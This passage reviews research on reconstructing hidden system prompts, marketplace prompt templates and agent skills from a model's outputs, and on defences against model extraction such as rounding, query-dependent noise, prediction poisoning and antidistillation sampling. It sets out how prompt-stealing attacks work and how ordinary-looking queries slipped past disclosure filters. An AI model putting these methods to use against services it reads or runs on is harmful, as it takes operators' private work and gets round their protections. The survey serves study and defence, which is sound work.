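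The researchers measured the similarity between replies from the same prompt for three open-ended questions, and even the highest similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.97 across the questions. They did not report this measure for the 282 test queries. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* makes the same comparison for its own prompts, each containing a task, a style or both. Its researchers reran the original prompt with a different random seed and compared the two sets of replies, also using cosine similarity.

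| Hidden part of the prompt | That part left blank | Original prompt run again |
|---|---|---|
| Task and style | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Style only | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Task only | 0.85 | 0.86 |

In the first row, the scores of an empty copy and a perfect copy differ by only 0.07. In the last row, the hidden instruction was to answer questions, which the model would have done anyway, so there was almost nothing to copy.

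These ceilings come from a different model, different questions and a different embedding model, so they can't be applied directly to the clones. But they show how much the ceiling matters. The share of the behaviour that a copy has recovered is

(copy − bare model) / (original against itself − bare model).

The clone's median score is 0.762, and the bare model's is 0.683. The clone closes 25% of the gap between the bare model and the ceiling if the ceiling is 1, 36% if it is 0.9, and about two thirds if it is 0.8. The published figures are therefore compatible with either a fairly poor copy or a fairly good one.

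### Moving the copy to another model

A competitor may want to run the copied prompt on a cheaper model. Qian and colleagues tested this with Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, still comparing its replies with those GPT-4o had given under the original prompt. The median similarity was 0.593 with no prompt, 0.622 with the original prompt and 0.637 with the clone.

So on another model, even the exact wording recovered little of the service's behaviour. The researchers conclude that the clone captured the behaviour better than the original text did. Another possibility is that the clone included some of GPT-4o's default behaviour, because it was built from GPT-4o's replies, and the original prompt did not need to specify that behaviour. The clone and the original differ by only 0.015, and the researchers give no margin of error.

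The method also assumes that one fixed prompt controls the whole application. To find out how common this is, Qian and colleagues searched GitHub for recent projects that use language models. Of 1,014 projects with system prompts in English, 334 (32.9%) used a single prompt. They consider this an underestimate, because some of the other projects were collections of prompts or test questions rather than applications. The sample consists of open-source projects, and commercial services may be built differently. The researchers expect their method to fail in a system that passes a request through several agents and shows only the final result.

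### Copying prompts that are for sale

In *PRSA*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a method for copying commercial prompts. PromptBase, an online marketplace, sells prompt templates with blanks for the customer's details. A typical listing shows the kind of task, one example input and its output. The researchers bought 360 templates in 18 categories, half written for GPT-3.5 and half for GPT-4, and tried to reproduce each one from its single example.

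They ran each copy and its original three times on each of two test inputs, then compared the outputs' meaning (using embeddings), grammatical structure, and overall distribution of text features. They divided each score by the similarity of the original's outputs to each other, a correction the prompt-cloning study did not make. A copy counted as a success if it reached 0.75 on the first two measures and 0.9 on the third.

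| Target | PRSA | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace prompts for GPT-3.5 | 31.7% | 8.3% |
| Marketplace prompts for GPT-4 | 46.1% | 17.8% |
| Apps in OpenAI's GPT Store | 52% | 39% |

The cost per successful copy was 1.3% to 2.1% of the purchase price for GPT-3.5 prompts and 11.6% to 12.3% for GPT-4 prompts. Twenty volunteers rated similarity without knowing which method had produced which output. They gave PRSA's copies the highest median ratings, though some noticed differences in meaning.

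This study lacks a bare-model baseline. If a listing advertises a template for product descriptions, a buyer could ask the model for a product description without the template, and Yang and colleagues do not report how similar the result would be. Their closest comparison is a stripped-down version of their own method, tested on six categories. It scored 0.59 for meaning and 0.63 for grammar, but 0.82 on the third measure, where the full method scored 0.91. The stripped-down version therefore did nearly as well as the full method on that measure, and most of the evidence comes from the other two.

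The GPT Store result covers 100 popular apps whose hidden prompts reportedly included protective instructions. The method also allowed asking an app to describe aspects of its prompt, so the result is not purely a test of inference. The researchers found a hidden joke in a mathematics app with more than a million conversations. Entering the number 4 in calculator mode set off a story told in text art, and the developer confirmed that the copied prompt was right. A rule with such a narrow trigger would be hard to infer from ordinary replies, and the researchers do not explain how they found it.

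Yang and colleagues expect their method to fail when an output mainly reflects the user's input, as in simple question answering. This fits the results for factual questions in the cloning study. The prompt has little influence on such replies, so they contain little information about it, and a competitor has less to gain.

### Reproducing one reply is not enough

In *On the Effectiveness of Prompt Stealing Attacks on In-The-Wild Prompts*, Tan, Shen and colleagues judged existing methods, including an earlier version of PRSA, less favourably. They tested the methods on 421 prompts that users had shared online. These came from a collection that averaged 77 words per prompt, compared with 7 to 23 words in three academic data sets.

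For each prompt, the copier saw one output. The researchers ran the recovered prompt and compared its output with the one the copier had seen. They used METEOR, a score from 0 to 1 that measures shared words and allows for synonyms and different word forms. PRSA scored at most 0.323. Tan and colleagues' method, which repeatedly revises the recovered prompt to bring its output closer to the target, scored 0.440.

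A functional copy may work even if its outputs share few words with the original's, since the original prompt would also produce different wording on a second run. Tan and colleagues don't report how closely outputs from separate runs of the original prompt matched. All the methods scored at least 0.87 on a measure of meaning, but this doesn't prove that the copies worked, because two texts on the same subject tend to score well.

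When GPT-4 revised the recovered prompts, METEOR for the output rose from 0.440 to 0.586, but METEOR for the prompt itself barely moved, from 0.253 to 0.260. The recovered prompts had picked up details from the output that the original prompt never mentioned. One original prompt had the model play a Catholic priest hearing confession, and the recovered version added an instruction to remind the person of God's infinite mercy. This addition makes the same reply more likely, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to somebody else under the original prompt.

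In the shop's case, a copier might see one reply about a frying pan and write a prompt that recommends frying pans. That prompt would reproduce the reply well but fail when the next customer wanted something else. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing words closely related to the example input. In an ablation test on six categories, leaving out this step lowered the similarity in meaning from 0.80 to 0.68. A fair test of a functional copy therefore needs inputs that the copier has not seen.

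### Copying an agent's hidden skills

*Daydreaming* (Tsai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used new inputs and included a floor and a ceiling. Its targets were agent skills, which are packages of instructions, reference data and small programs that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. A company can run a skill on its own servers and sell the results without showing customers the files. In the main experiment, the copier saw only the skill's public name and description, the agent's final answers and any files it returned.

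The researchers copied seven skills, each from agents running on three different models. They sent the agent tasks whose results would depend on the hidden skill's contents. They then installed the copied skills on another model, GLM-5.3, and gave it five new tasks. Automatic tests checked whether it completed each task and how many intermediate requirements it met. GLM-5.3 also attempted the tasks with no skill and with the original skill.

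The table shows the percentage of intermediate checks passed. The last two rows rescale each average so that 0% is the score with no skill and 100% is the score with the original skill.

| Task | No skill | Copy from Claude Opus 5 | Copy from GPT-5.6 Sol | Copy from Kimi K3 | Original skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein expression | 79 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 86 |
| Airport planning | 36 | 50 | 57 | 50 | 57 |
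| Purchaser planning | 100 | 86 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| Network intrusion | 15 | 71 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Dependency audit | 54 | 75 | 79 | 93 | 79 |
| Average | 57 | 76 | 67 | 81 | 84 |
| Checks recovered | 0 | 71.6 | 35.8 | 86.8 | 100 |
| Whole tasks recovered | 0 | 27.3 | 18.2 | 72.7 | 100 |

According to the abstract, the method recovered 86.8% of the original skills' capability across seven skills and four models. But the main results cover three models, and 86.8% is the figure for the best of them, Kimi K3. The average of the three is about 65%. The abstract also gives a median of 32 queries per skill, which is consistent with the three models' averages of 31.3 to 32.8. Copying a skill cost between $3.47 and $15.07.

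Even the 86.8% depends partly on the protein and dependency tasks, where the Kimi K3 copy passed more checks than the original skill, making up for its shortfall elsewhere. If each task's score were capped at the original's, the figure would fall to about 66%. Jagielski and colleagues' distinction between accuracy and fidelity applies here. A customer would be happy with a copy that outperforms the original, but its extra successes don't show that the copier learned what was in the hidden files.

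Network intrusion is the most informative task because the original skill made by far the biggest difference there, raising the pass rate from 15% to 100%. The copies reached between 40% and 71%, and none of them completed the whole task, which the original did every time. The agent could already do the purchaser task perfectly with no skill, and two of the copies made it perform worse.

A control experiment shows that the copies contained information from the service. When the researchers had a model write the skills from their public descriptions alone, the agent passed only 37% of checks, fewer than with no skill. But a simpler method, which prepared all its tasks in advance, completed more whole tasks than Daydreaming on two of the three models. With Claude Opus 5, for example, its copies completed 53% of tasks and Daydreaming's completed 40%, though Daydreaming's copies passed more checks.

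Results also seem to vary greatly between attempts. For a later experiment, Tsai and colleagues made a fresh set of copies from Claude Opus 5 with the same default settings. These passed 39.5% of checks, compared with 76.4% for the earlier set. They warn against comparing separate runs, but a copier who gets only one attempt could end up with something worse than no skill.

Other studies of agents measure sameness differently. *AgentXRay* (2026) compares the structure of the code that the copy and the original produce, without running it, and checks this measure by having three people judge 30 pairs of outputs. *Behavioral Skill Reconstruction* (Hua, Xu and Li, 2026) accounts for the bare-model baseline when choosing targets, by counting only what the model can't do without the hidden skill.

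The Daydreaming copies resembled the original files very little. Those made from Claude Opus 5 contained one of the original skills' 104 exact constants and one of their 31 threshold rules, yet they closed most of the gap in checks passed. Tsai and colleagues also prove that exact recovery is sometimes impossible. If a skill includes a file that the agent never uses, changing that file has no effect on any result, so a copier choosing between two equally likely versions of it can only guess, however many results they collect. A system prompt has no such unused part, because the model reads all of it every time.

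## What in a prompt is harder to recover than a model's parameters?

The model processes every line of a system prompt, but a line can have no visible effect on the replies. Some rules apply too rarely to show, the model ignores others, and some require what it would have done anyway. The author's reasons are even harder to recover, because the model has no access to them unless the author wrote them in the prompt.

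The weights of a simple model are much easier to recover. In the earlier logistic regression, with weights of 1 and −2 and an offset of 0.5, raising the first weight to 1.1 would raise the confidence for the input (1, 0) from 0.8176 to 0.8320. It would also change the confidence for every other input in which x₁ isn't zero. The copier also knows the formula, so they know how many numbers are missing and where each one belongs.

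Nobody outside the shop knows how many lines its prompt has. If the owner changed the telephone number in line 5, the replies about frying pans would barely change. Finding a rarely used rule is hard in the same way as copying the neural networks that require exponentially many queries. But if the prompt omits the reason for a rule, no number of queries will reveal it.

### Lines that leave little or no trace

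Suppose the burst-cooker rule applies to one message in 10,000, and a copier learns from the replies to ordinary customer messages. After 1,000 replies, the copier has less than a 10% chance of having seen the rule applied. It would take about 30,000 replies to raise that chance to 95%.

A single message about a burst cooker triggers the rule, so the hard part for a copier is thinking of the question. Anyone who knows kitchenware might try a question about safety, but they would be much less likely to guess a rule about one faulty batch of saucepans. Even the right question may reveal only part of a rule. If a message only reports a burst cooker, the reply shows that the assistant gives out the safety team's number, but not that it refuses to discuss other subjects.

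Models also neglect some of their instructions. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They then tested prompts that stated different numbers of these requirements. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when the prompt stated it alone. With 19 requirements in the prompt, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Meta's Llama 3.3. GPT-4o's compliance with the instruction to use analogies and examples fell by about 81%.

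These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably miss fewer instructions. But commercial prompts can run to thousands of words, so there are more instructions to follow. If the shop's assistant doesn't follow line 4 and recommends products without regard to brand, a copier has no practical way to learn from its replies that the owner wanted it to favour the shop's own brand.

Rules that the model would follow anyway cause the opposite problem, because the behaviour is easy to see but is no evidence that the prompt asks for it. In another part of the study, three models worked from prompts that left out half of the 20 requirements. In 41.1% of cases, a model still met the omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 65.2% for those taken from real developers' prompts. Many of the requirements developers write may therefore have little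 effect on the model's behaviour.

Line 2 of the shop's prompt, which asks for warm and plain writing, is probably of this kind. A copier can learn almost nothing from a friendly reply about whether line 2 exists. The refund limit, by contrast, is a conditional requirement, which applies only in certain situations, and the share for those was just 22.9%. A model with no prompt is unlikely to settle on $50, so a copier who finds that limit can be fairly sure that somebody wrote it into the prompt.

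A copier cannot recover the reason for choosing $50 from the agent's behavior. Tsai and colleagues proved that a copier can only guess at the contents of a file the agent never uses, and the same argument applies to reasons.

Even if the copier suspects that the reason was either staff costs or fraud, a million queries won't help them tell which. An extra comma in the prompt is easier to detect, at least in principle, because it slightly changes the model's output probabilities. Asking the assistant doesn't help either, because the model has only the text and would have to make up an answer.

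### Evil twins

A prompt can also work without making sense to a human reader. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 ordinary instructions and searched for other token strings that would make Vicuna, a small open model, respond similarly. Many of the results were unreadable strings, which the researchers call evil twins. For "Describe the star formation process", the search produced "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect".

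They measured functional distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which appeared earlier in the proof about candidate prompts. For an original prompt p and a substitute q, it is

D(p‖q) = the average of log P(y | p) − log P(y | q),

where the replies y come from the model running the original prompt. For comparison, the researchers showed GPT-4 the same 100 replies that they had used in the search and asked it to suggest a prompt that could have produced them.

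| Original instruction | Distance of GPT-4's suggestion | Distance of the evil twin |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil | 19.4 | 3.7 |
| Create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform | 15.9 | 1.6 |

The search ended closer to the original than GPT-4's suggestion in 92% of cases when it started from that suggestion, but in only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens.

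The twins are close to the original prompts only in comparison with GPT-4's suggestions. If the logarithms are natural, a distance of 4.4 means that a typical reply is about 80 times less probable under the twin than under the original. For GPT-4's suggestion, the factor is about 12 million. Someone who could compute these probabilities could often tell a twin from the original after one or two replies, although a reader would probably notice little difference.

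The comparison also makes ordinary paraphrases look worse than they are. GPT-4's suggestion for the second instruction was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which is on the right subject but omits the request for two ways. The twin contained "két", Hungarian for "two".

Many of the twins also worked on other models. GPT-4 judged whether the replies to 100 twins answered the original instructions. It gave the top rating to 71 replies from a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, 75 from Google's Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. This test is looser than the distance, because two very different replies can both answer an instruction.

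Later studies found that such strings are less meaningless than they look. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) analysed 208 strings of ten tokens in *Evil twins are not that evil*, each built to make a model produce one exact continuation. In 73.2% of the strings, they could delete at least one token without changing the output. The last token nearly always mattered and often led naturally into the continuation. Some of the remaining tokens were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace, while others were keywords that only related words could replace, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". They got similar results with five other models.

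*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) tested whether models can extract information from unreadable text. Models answering questions from garbled passages kept 82.0% of their original accuracy on one set of questions and 61.6% on another, taken from a collection of mathematics problems.

*Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* found that making a disguised prompt less readable also made the model's replies less like those from the original prompt. The researchers avoided this problem by no longer requiring the prompt to be text. A model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and they searched for new lists that didn't have to match any token. On one set of questions, replies under these prompts had a similarity of 0.82 to the original's replies, compared with 0.80 between separate runs of the original. The researchers kept the best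 score reached during each search, which slightly overstates how well the method works, but the result still shows that a prompt can work without having any wording.

Evil twins are a poor tool for copying a hidden prompt, because the search for them needs full access to a model's weights and sometimes fails. The tests also used short instructions rather than long system prompts. But the results show that a copy can work without being understandable. A rival shop could have a string that reproduced the assistant's behaviour without knowing which token to change to raise the refund limit to $60.

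### Thirty hidden skills

Hua and colleagues measured which kinds of hidden content a copier can work out from ordinary answers. They took 30 agent skills, nine from a benchmark and 21 from public collections, and ran them on five models from four developers. The copier was a program built on one of those models, DeepSeek V4 Flash. It started from a skill's public description, sent the service ordinary tasks and wrote code to imitate the answers. It then looked for inputs on which its code and the service gave different answers, and corrected the code.

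The researchers chose skills with a definite right answer for every input. With each skill, at least one model had to be right at least 60% of the time, and at least 25 percentage points more often than without it. These criteria exclude most instructions that a model ignores and most rules that it would follow anyway, so the results describe content that measurably changes a model's answers.

The researchers scored each copy by the share of new inputs, 150 or 800 per skill, for which it gave exactly the right output. They compared this with a floor, the score of a trivial program such as one that always gives the most common answer.

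| Hidden content | Skills | Median score | Skills above the floor | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of rules | 3 | 87% | 3 | Missing a factor |
| Thresholds and decision rules | 5 | 83% | 4 | Imprecise queries |
| Lookup tables | 10 | 82% | 7 | Too few queries |
| Procedures | 6 | 77% | 4 | Writing the program |
| Numeric formulas | 6 | 43% | 3 | Recalling the formula |

The standard budget was 54 queries for each benchmark skill and 82 for each of the other 21 skills. However, the medians for those 21 come from a comparison in which the service answered 162 inputs per skill, so if the extra answers helped, the medians overstate what 82 queries would achieve.

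Three of the six formulas scored between 86% and 100% and the other three scored about zero, so the 43% median for formulas doesn't describe a typical case. The figure for combinations of rules is based on only three skills.

The copier could not have done this well by guessing from the public descriptions. When it wrote programs for the 21 skills without sending any queries, 15 of the programs scored no better than the floor. One exception was the program for counting working days, which scored 73% because that skill mostly follows a standard convention.

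### Why some copies failed

Hua and colleagues identified six bottlenecks in the copying process by changing one part at a time and checking whether the score improved.

The simplest obstacle was that the queries revealed too few entries. One skill translated descriptions of manufacturing faults into standard codes, using a private codebook with 230 entries. The copier's 24 queries revealed three of them, and the copy scored 0%. Even perfect use of those three would have given only about 2%, because one entry can't be inferred from another. Copies of a pricing skill with a few dozen entries had a median score of 100%. More queries helped with some tables but not others. On one model, raising the number of queries from 6 to 96 increased the score for one table from 9% to 82%, but for another only from 5% to 7%.

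A copier can also overlook a relevant factor. One skill added up bonuses for city districts in the computer game Civilization VI. The game's Government Plaza gives some neighbouring districts an extra point, but the skill's public description didn't mention it. The copy stayed at about 60% until the researchers told the copier about this factor, then reached 100%. The burst-cooker rule is similarly hard to find because nothing in the shop's public description hints at it.

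Sometimes the copier looked in the right place, but its queries were too widely spaced. It missed the exact cut-offs in a skill for detecting malicious network traffic, such as contact with more than 100 ports, and its copy scored 50%, no better than the floor. When the researchers designed queries by hand to search around the cut-offs, the score rose to between 96% and 100%. Tsai and colleagues proved that a binary search can locate a single cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 1/128 in six queries, but that the error can be 1/14 or more if the copier fixes all six in advance.

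The copier sometimes had good examples but couldn't write the program that produced them. One skill simulated a computer's memory cache with several linked queues, and the copy scored 13%, below its floor of 18%. Another sorted map features into three colour classes using a rule based on remainders, and its copies scored between 28% and 35%, also below the floor. When the service returned its working as well as its answers, the second skill became fully recoverable on both models tested.

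The fifth bottleneck was recall. A powerlifting skill scored lifters with DOTS, a formula for comparing competitors of different body weights, but the copier assumed a better-known formula called Wilks. The two agree to within about 1% for lifters between 60 and 125 kilograms, so the wrong formula passed the copier's own checks. They differ by 5% to 6% at 40 and 200 kilograms. The copy scored about 0%, and naming the right formula fixed it. The score is harsh, since a 1% error might be acceptable to someone who wanted rough comparisons, but the copier had the wrong rule, and most of the evidence it was likely to collect would not have revealed the mistake.

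The last bottleneck was a service that applied its own skill badly. One skill modelled the tension in a machine that moves material between rollers, and the service answered only 12 of the copier's 24 queries correctly. The copy learned from the wrong answers and scored 0%, but it reached 100% when given correct ones. Hua and colleagues scored copies against what the skill's files specify, so this test measures accuracy rather than fidelity. A copy that reproduced all the service's mistakes would have failed, even though a customer couldn't have told it apart from the service.

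These results apply best to the parts of a prompt that resemble a small program, such as the shop's refund limit. The study didn't test creative skills or those that depend heavily on judgement, which Hua and colleagues write would need other measures, such as human evaluation. Its medians therefore don't cover the instruction to write warmly and plainly. All the skills tested were public, so none came from a company that had tried to keep its work secret.

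### Filters and vaguer descriptions

Hua and colleagues also tested two defences, the first of which was a pair of filters designed to stop disclosure. One used a language model to flag requests that seemed to seek hidden instructions, and the other blocked replies that shared too much wording with the skill's files. The filters caught all four direct requests for disclosure that the researchers included for comparison. The first filter flagged 17 (6.7%) of the copier's 252 ordinary-looking queries. The second filter blocked none of the replies, because they contained almost none of the hidden wording.

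At that rate, a copier who sent 82 queries would trigger five or six flags. Whether that would expose the copier depends on how often the filter flags honest customers, which the researchers didn't report. They also didn't repeat the copying without the 17 flagged queries.

The other defence was to have a language model rewrite 21 of the skills' public descriptions to remove hints about how the skills worked. Agents could still pick the right skill for a task 96.2% of the time, down from 99.5%, but the median change in the copies' scores was zero. Three copies' scores fell by at least 20 percentage points, and four others rose by at least that much. One fell from 89% to 10% because the copier no longer knew which items to ask about. Another rose from 4% to 54% because the vaguer description led the copier to ask a wider range of questions.

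### When a copier needs the intent

A rival shop might reply that it doesn't care why the limit is $50. It wants an assistant that handles refunds, and a copied rule does this whether or not anyone understands it. Even the original shop's staff may not remember the reason for the limit. The successful copies in the 30-skill study support this view, since they were mostly different programs from the originals but gave the right answers. Tsai and colleagues argue that the company's loss in such a case is its position as the only seller, because the copier has a substitute to install elsewhere.

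This reply is strong as long as the copy meets the same kinds of message, on the same model, under the same conditions. It weakens first on new inputs. Suppose a copier has seen refunds only for single items. A limit of $50 per item and a limit of $50 per order would both fit those replies. When a customer returns three $40 pans, a copy with the per-item limit approves the $120 refund, while a copy with the per-order limit calls a member of staff. A copier who knew that the owner wanted to cap the cost of each decision would choose the per-order limit without having seen such a case.

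A change of model can also break a copy. If the model already writes plainly, a copier has no reason to include an instruction to do so. *What Prompts Don't Say* compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20% after an update, almost twice the rate for stated ones. After one GPT-4o update, the model was 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. The shop's line 2 may have no effect today but still protect the owner after a model change, while a copy without it would depend on the model's default behavior. Copied skills also work better on some models than on others. In the experiments by Tsai and colleagues, copies made from Claude Opus 5 were useful on all four models tested, but those made from GPT-5.6 Sol gave no measurable benefit on Opus 5.

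The missing reason matters most when the rival has to decide whether to change the limit. If the shop set its limit because staff time is expensive, a rise in wages is a reason to increase it. If the limit is there to deter fraud, higher wages are mostly irrelevant, and a run of false claims is a reason to reduce it. The rival can't tell which reason applies. It could copy the original shop's changes, which works as long as the original service stays open and the two shops face similar costs and customers. If the rival pays its staff twice as much, it can't learn from the original shop's replies whether $50 was ever the right limit for its own business.

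## Did rounding or perturbing outputs stop model extraction?

A rival can learn only from what a service returns, so companies have tried returning less information or slightly wrong answers. In tests on classifiers, this usually made copies harder to make or less exact, but did not prevent copying. Altering answers according to the query worked better than adding the same noise to every answer, though the advantage shrank when copiers changed tactics. Tests on language models have begun to show the same pattern.

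### Rounding the confidence values

Attackers could still copy logistic regression models without any confidence values, but they needed 50 to 100 times as many queries. Rounding the values is milder than withholding them, and it suits customers who need only a rough figure. Suppose the service in the earlier example, with weights of 1 and −2 and an offset of 0.5, rounds its answers to one decimal place.

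| Input (x₁, x₂) | True confidence | Rounded p | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.6 | 0.405 | β ≈ 0.41 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8176 | 0.8 | 1.386 | w₁ ≈ 0.98 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | 0.2 | −1.386 | w₂ ≈ −1.79 |

The copied weights are off by about 2% and 10%, and the offset by 19%. But these errors partly cancel out and barely move the boundary, so if both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the copy and the original still give the same yes-or-no answer for about 99% of inputs.

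A copier can get a closer match by sending more queries to find where the rounded answer changes. Repeating an input doesn't help, because it always returns the same rounded number. With x₂ at zero, the answer changes from 0.6 to 0.7 where the true confidence is 0.65, and from 0.7 to 0.8 where it is 0.75. Binary search finds these changes at x₁ = 0.119 and x₁ = 0.599, using about 20 queries in total. Between these points, ln(p/(1 − p)) rises by 0.480, from 0.619 to 1.099. Since x₁ also rises by 0.480, the copier learns that the first weight is 1 despite the rounding.

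Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding the outputs of trained models. For logistic regression with several categories, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three made the copies less accurate, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone. BigML already rounded to five places at the time, while Amazon returned 16 significant digits.

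Rounding protected some decision trees because it can give two end points the same confidence value. For example, 0.8412 and 0.8409 both become 0.841. Of six trees that sorted inputs into categories, four became much harder to copy when confidence values were rounded to three or four decimal places. For the other two, rounding didn't weaken the attack until it reached two decimal places. Two further trees predicted numbers, such as a price, and rounding their confidence values gave no protection because each end point already returned a different number.

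### Noise that ignores the query

Random noise is easier to remove than rounding because it changes from one reply to the next. If a service adds random errors with a mean of zero to its confidence values, averaging 100 replies to the same input cuts the typical error to a tenth. For labels, the earlier bound on majority voting contains the factor 1/(1 − 2ρ)², where ρ is the chance of a wrong label. This factor is about 1.6 when 10% of labels are wrong, 25 when 40% are wrong and 2,500 when 49% are wrong, so this kind of noise becomes a serious obstacle only when the answers are almost useless.

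Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured the cost of copying a linear classifier with 64 inputs. Without a defence, they copied it very closely with 900 queries, or $0.09 at Amazon's price. When the server gave the wrong label 40% of the time, an equally close copy took 36,546 queries, or $3.65. They used a different algorithm against the noisy server, so the noise may not account for all of the fortyfold increase. The defence would have ruined the service for honest customers but added less than $4 to the cost of copying the model.

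Storing each noisy answer for reuse would defeat simple averaging, but a copier could then send slightly different inputs and average over those.

Differential privacy adds noise to limit how much a model reveals about any one record in its training data, but this does not by itself prevent extraction. Tramèr and colleagues gave the example of a learning program that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The resulting model reveals nothing about any record, yet an attacker can copy it exactly with a few queries. They suggested applying differential privacy to the weights instead, so that nobody could use the models' answers to tell two very similar models apart, but left open how to do this and how much noise it would require.

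### Noise that depends on the query

Majority voting works only if the right answer is the more common one. A defender can therefore put most of the noise on the queries where the copier most needs a clear answer. Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang designed such a defence in 2014, in which the server answers each query with a classifier drawn at random from a range of similar linear classifiers.

In the two-feature example with x₁ at 0.1, the label changes at x₂ = 0.3. Nearly every classifier that the server might draw would answer no at x₂ = 0.9, so a customer who sends that input would not notice the randomness. At x₂ = 0.3, about half would answer yes. A binary search for the boundary closes in on this point, so the answers it gets become essentially random.

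Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that their efficient attacks failed against this defence. On the inputs that one of their algorithms chose, the chance of a wrong label was close to one half, and the attacker could not predict where that chance exceeded one half. They then tried a less efficient attack, in which they sent random inputs, added up those labelled yes, subtracted those labelled no, and used the direction of the result as an estimate of the weights. This method tolerates noisy answers near the boundary because inputs there contribute little to the estimate.

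This method copied the classifiers to within an error of about 0.1 using at most 10,000 queries. Reducing the error to 0.001 took about ten million. At Amazon's price, the rougher copy still cost at most $1, but the closer one cost about $1,000, compared with nine cents for an even closer copy of an undefended classifier.

Based on these results, Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggested that there is "no free lunch", meaning that a service might have to give up some accuracy to prevent extraction. They did not prove this, but proposed it for further study. *Model Privacy* (2025) develops a general theory of the trade-off between usefulness and protection, and also favours perturbations that depend on the query.

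In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2020) found that passive defences, such as returning less detailed predictions, did not prevent the copying of neural networks. A copier normally trains a new network by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each example. Their defence alters the returned probabilities so that these adjustments go in an unhelpful direction. It withstood tens of thousands of queries and raised the copy's error rate by a factor of up to 85, with little effect on honest users.

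An error 85 times as high can turn a good copy into a useless one, but that was the best result rather than a typical one. The need to keep the service useful also limits the defense. Most customers would want the altered probabilities to still rank the right category first, and if they do, a copier can ignore the numbers and train on the labels alone. This takes more queries, but the earlier attacks on labels show that it can work.

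In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks With Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa (2020) tried to avoid this tension by giving incorrect predictions only to queries that look unlike the data the model was built for. Ordinary customers should get correct answers, while a copier who sends unusual inputs trains on false ones. Tang (2024) reported that a later defence, ModelGuard, protected models significantly better than earlier ones against copiers who adapt to the defence, with less harm to honest users.

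Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, proved a limit on defences that detect copiers by analysing their queries. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches copiers before they succeed. If noisy parity is as hard as cryptographers assume, no efficient defence of this kind can be sound and also meet a basic form of completeness for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute.

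Noisy parity is the problem that makes some hidden Markov models hard to learn from random examples. Here, a copier can use that difficulty to disguise carefully chosen queries as ordinary ones. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that monitoring queries will catch every copier. It does not cover language models or defences that perturb the answers given to everyone.

### Token probabilities and the last layer of a language model

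Language model APIs once commonly returned token probabilities, which revealed some of the models' weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of weights from two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in queries. This layer converts the model's final internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

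The attack works because the internal state contains far fewer numbers than the vocabulary contains tokens. If the state has two numbers and the vocabulary has five tokens, for example, each reply comes with a list of five scores, and every list is a weighted sum of the same two underlying lists. Once a copier has two independent lists, all later ones are combinations of them. The number of independent lists therefore reveals the size of the state, and the lists reveal the last layer, up to a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the scores. The attack does not recover the layers below, which contain most of a large model's weights.

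OpenAI and Google responded by changing their APIs to make the attack harder. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers have restricted access to token probabilities because of the risk of extraction. This is the language model equivalent of omitting confidence values. It blocks attacks that need exact numbers, but a competitor can still train on the text that customers receive.

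### Replies that make poor training material

Training one model on another's replies is called distillation. The model that supplies the replies is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, tried to make a teacher's replies useful to read but harmful to learn from. Their method changes the probability of each possible next token i so that it is proportional to

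exp(log pᵢ / T + λΔᵢ),

where pᵢ is the teacher's ordinary probability and T is the temperature. Δᵢ estimates how much worse a student would become by learning that token, and λ sets the strength of the defence. When λ is zero, the teacher writes as usual.

The provider doesn't know which student a competitor will train, so it uses a small model as a stand-in. It copies this model and shifts the copy's weights slightly in the direction that most rapidly worsens performance on a chosen task. Δᵢ is positive if the copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does. A student trained on such tokens should move in the same harmful direction. The provider has to run both small models for every token of every reply.

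The test used mathematics problems, a teacher with 7 billion parameters, and a student and a stand-in from different model families. Students trained on the teacher's replies did worse than the same model without that training, even though the teacher still answered 70% of the problems correctly. Raising the temperature had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

Honest customers would notice the defence, because it gives everyone fewer correct answers and less readable reasoning. At a setting where the teacher's accuracy was 70.8%, the reply to a question about a painter's sales began with the word "fiber" several times and a refusal to help with sales calculations, but then solved the problem correctly. At a weaker setting, with 82% accuracy, the reasoning in another reply was readable apart from a few odd phrases near the end.

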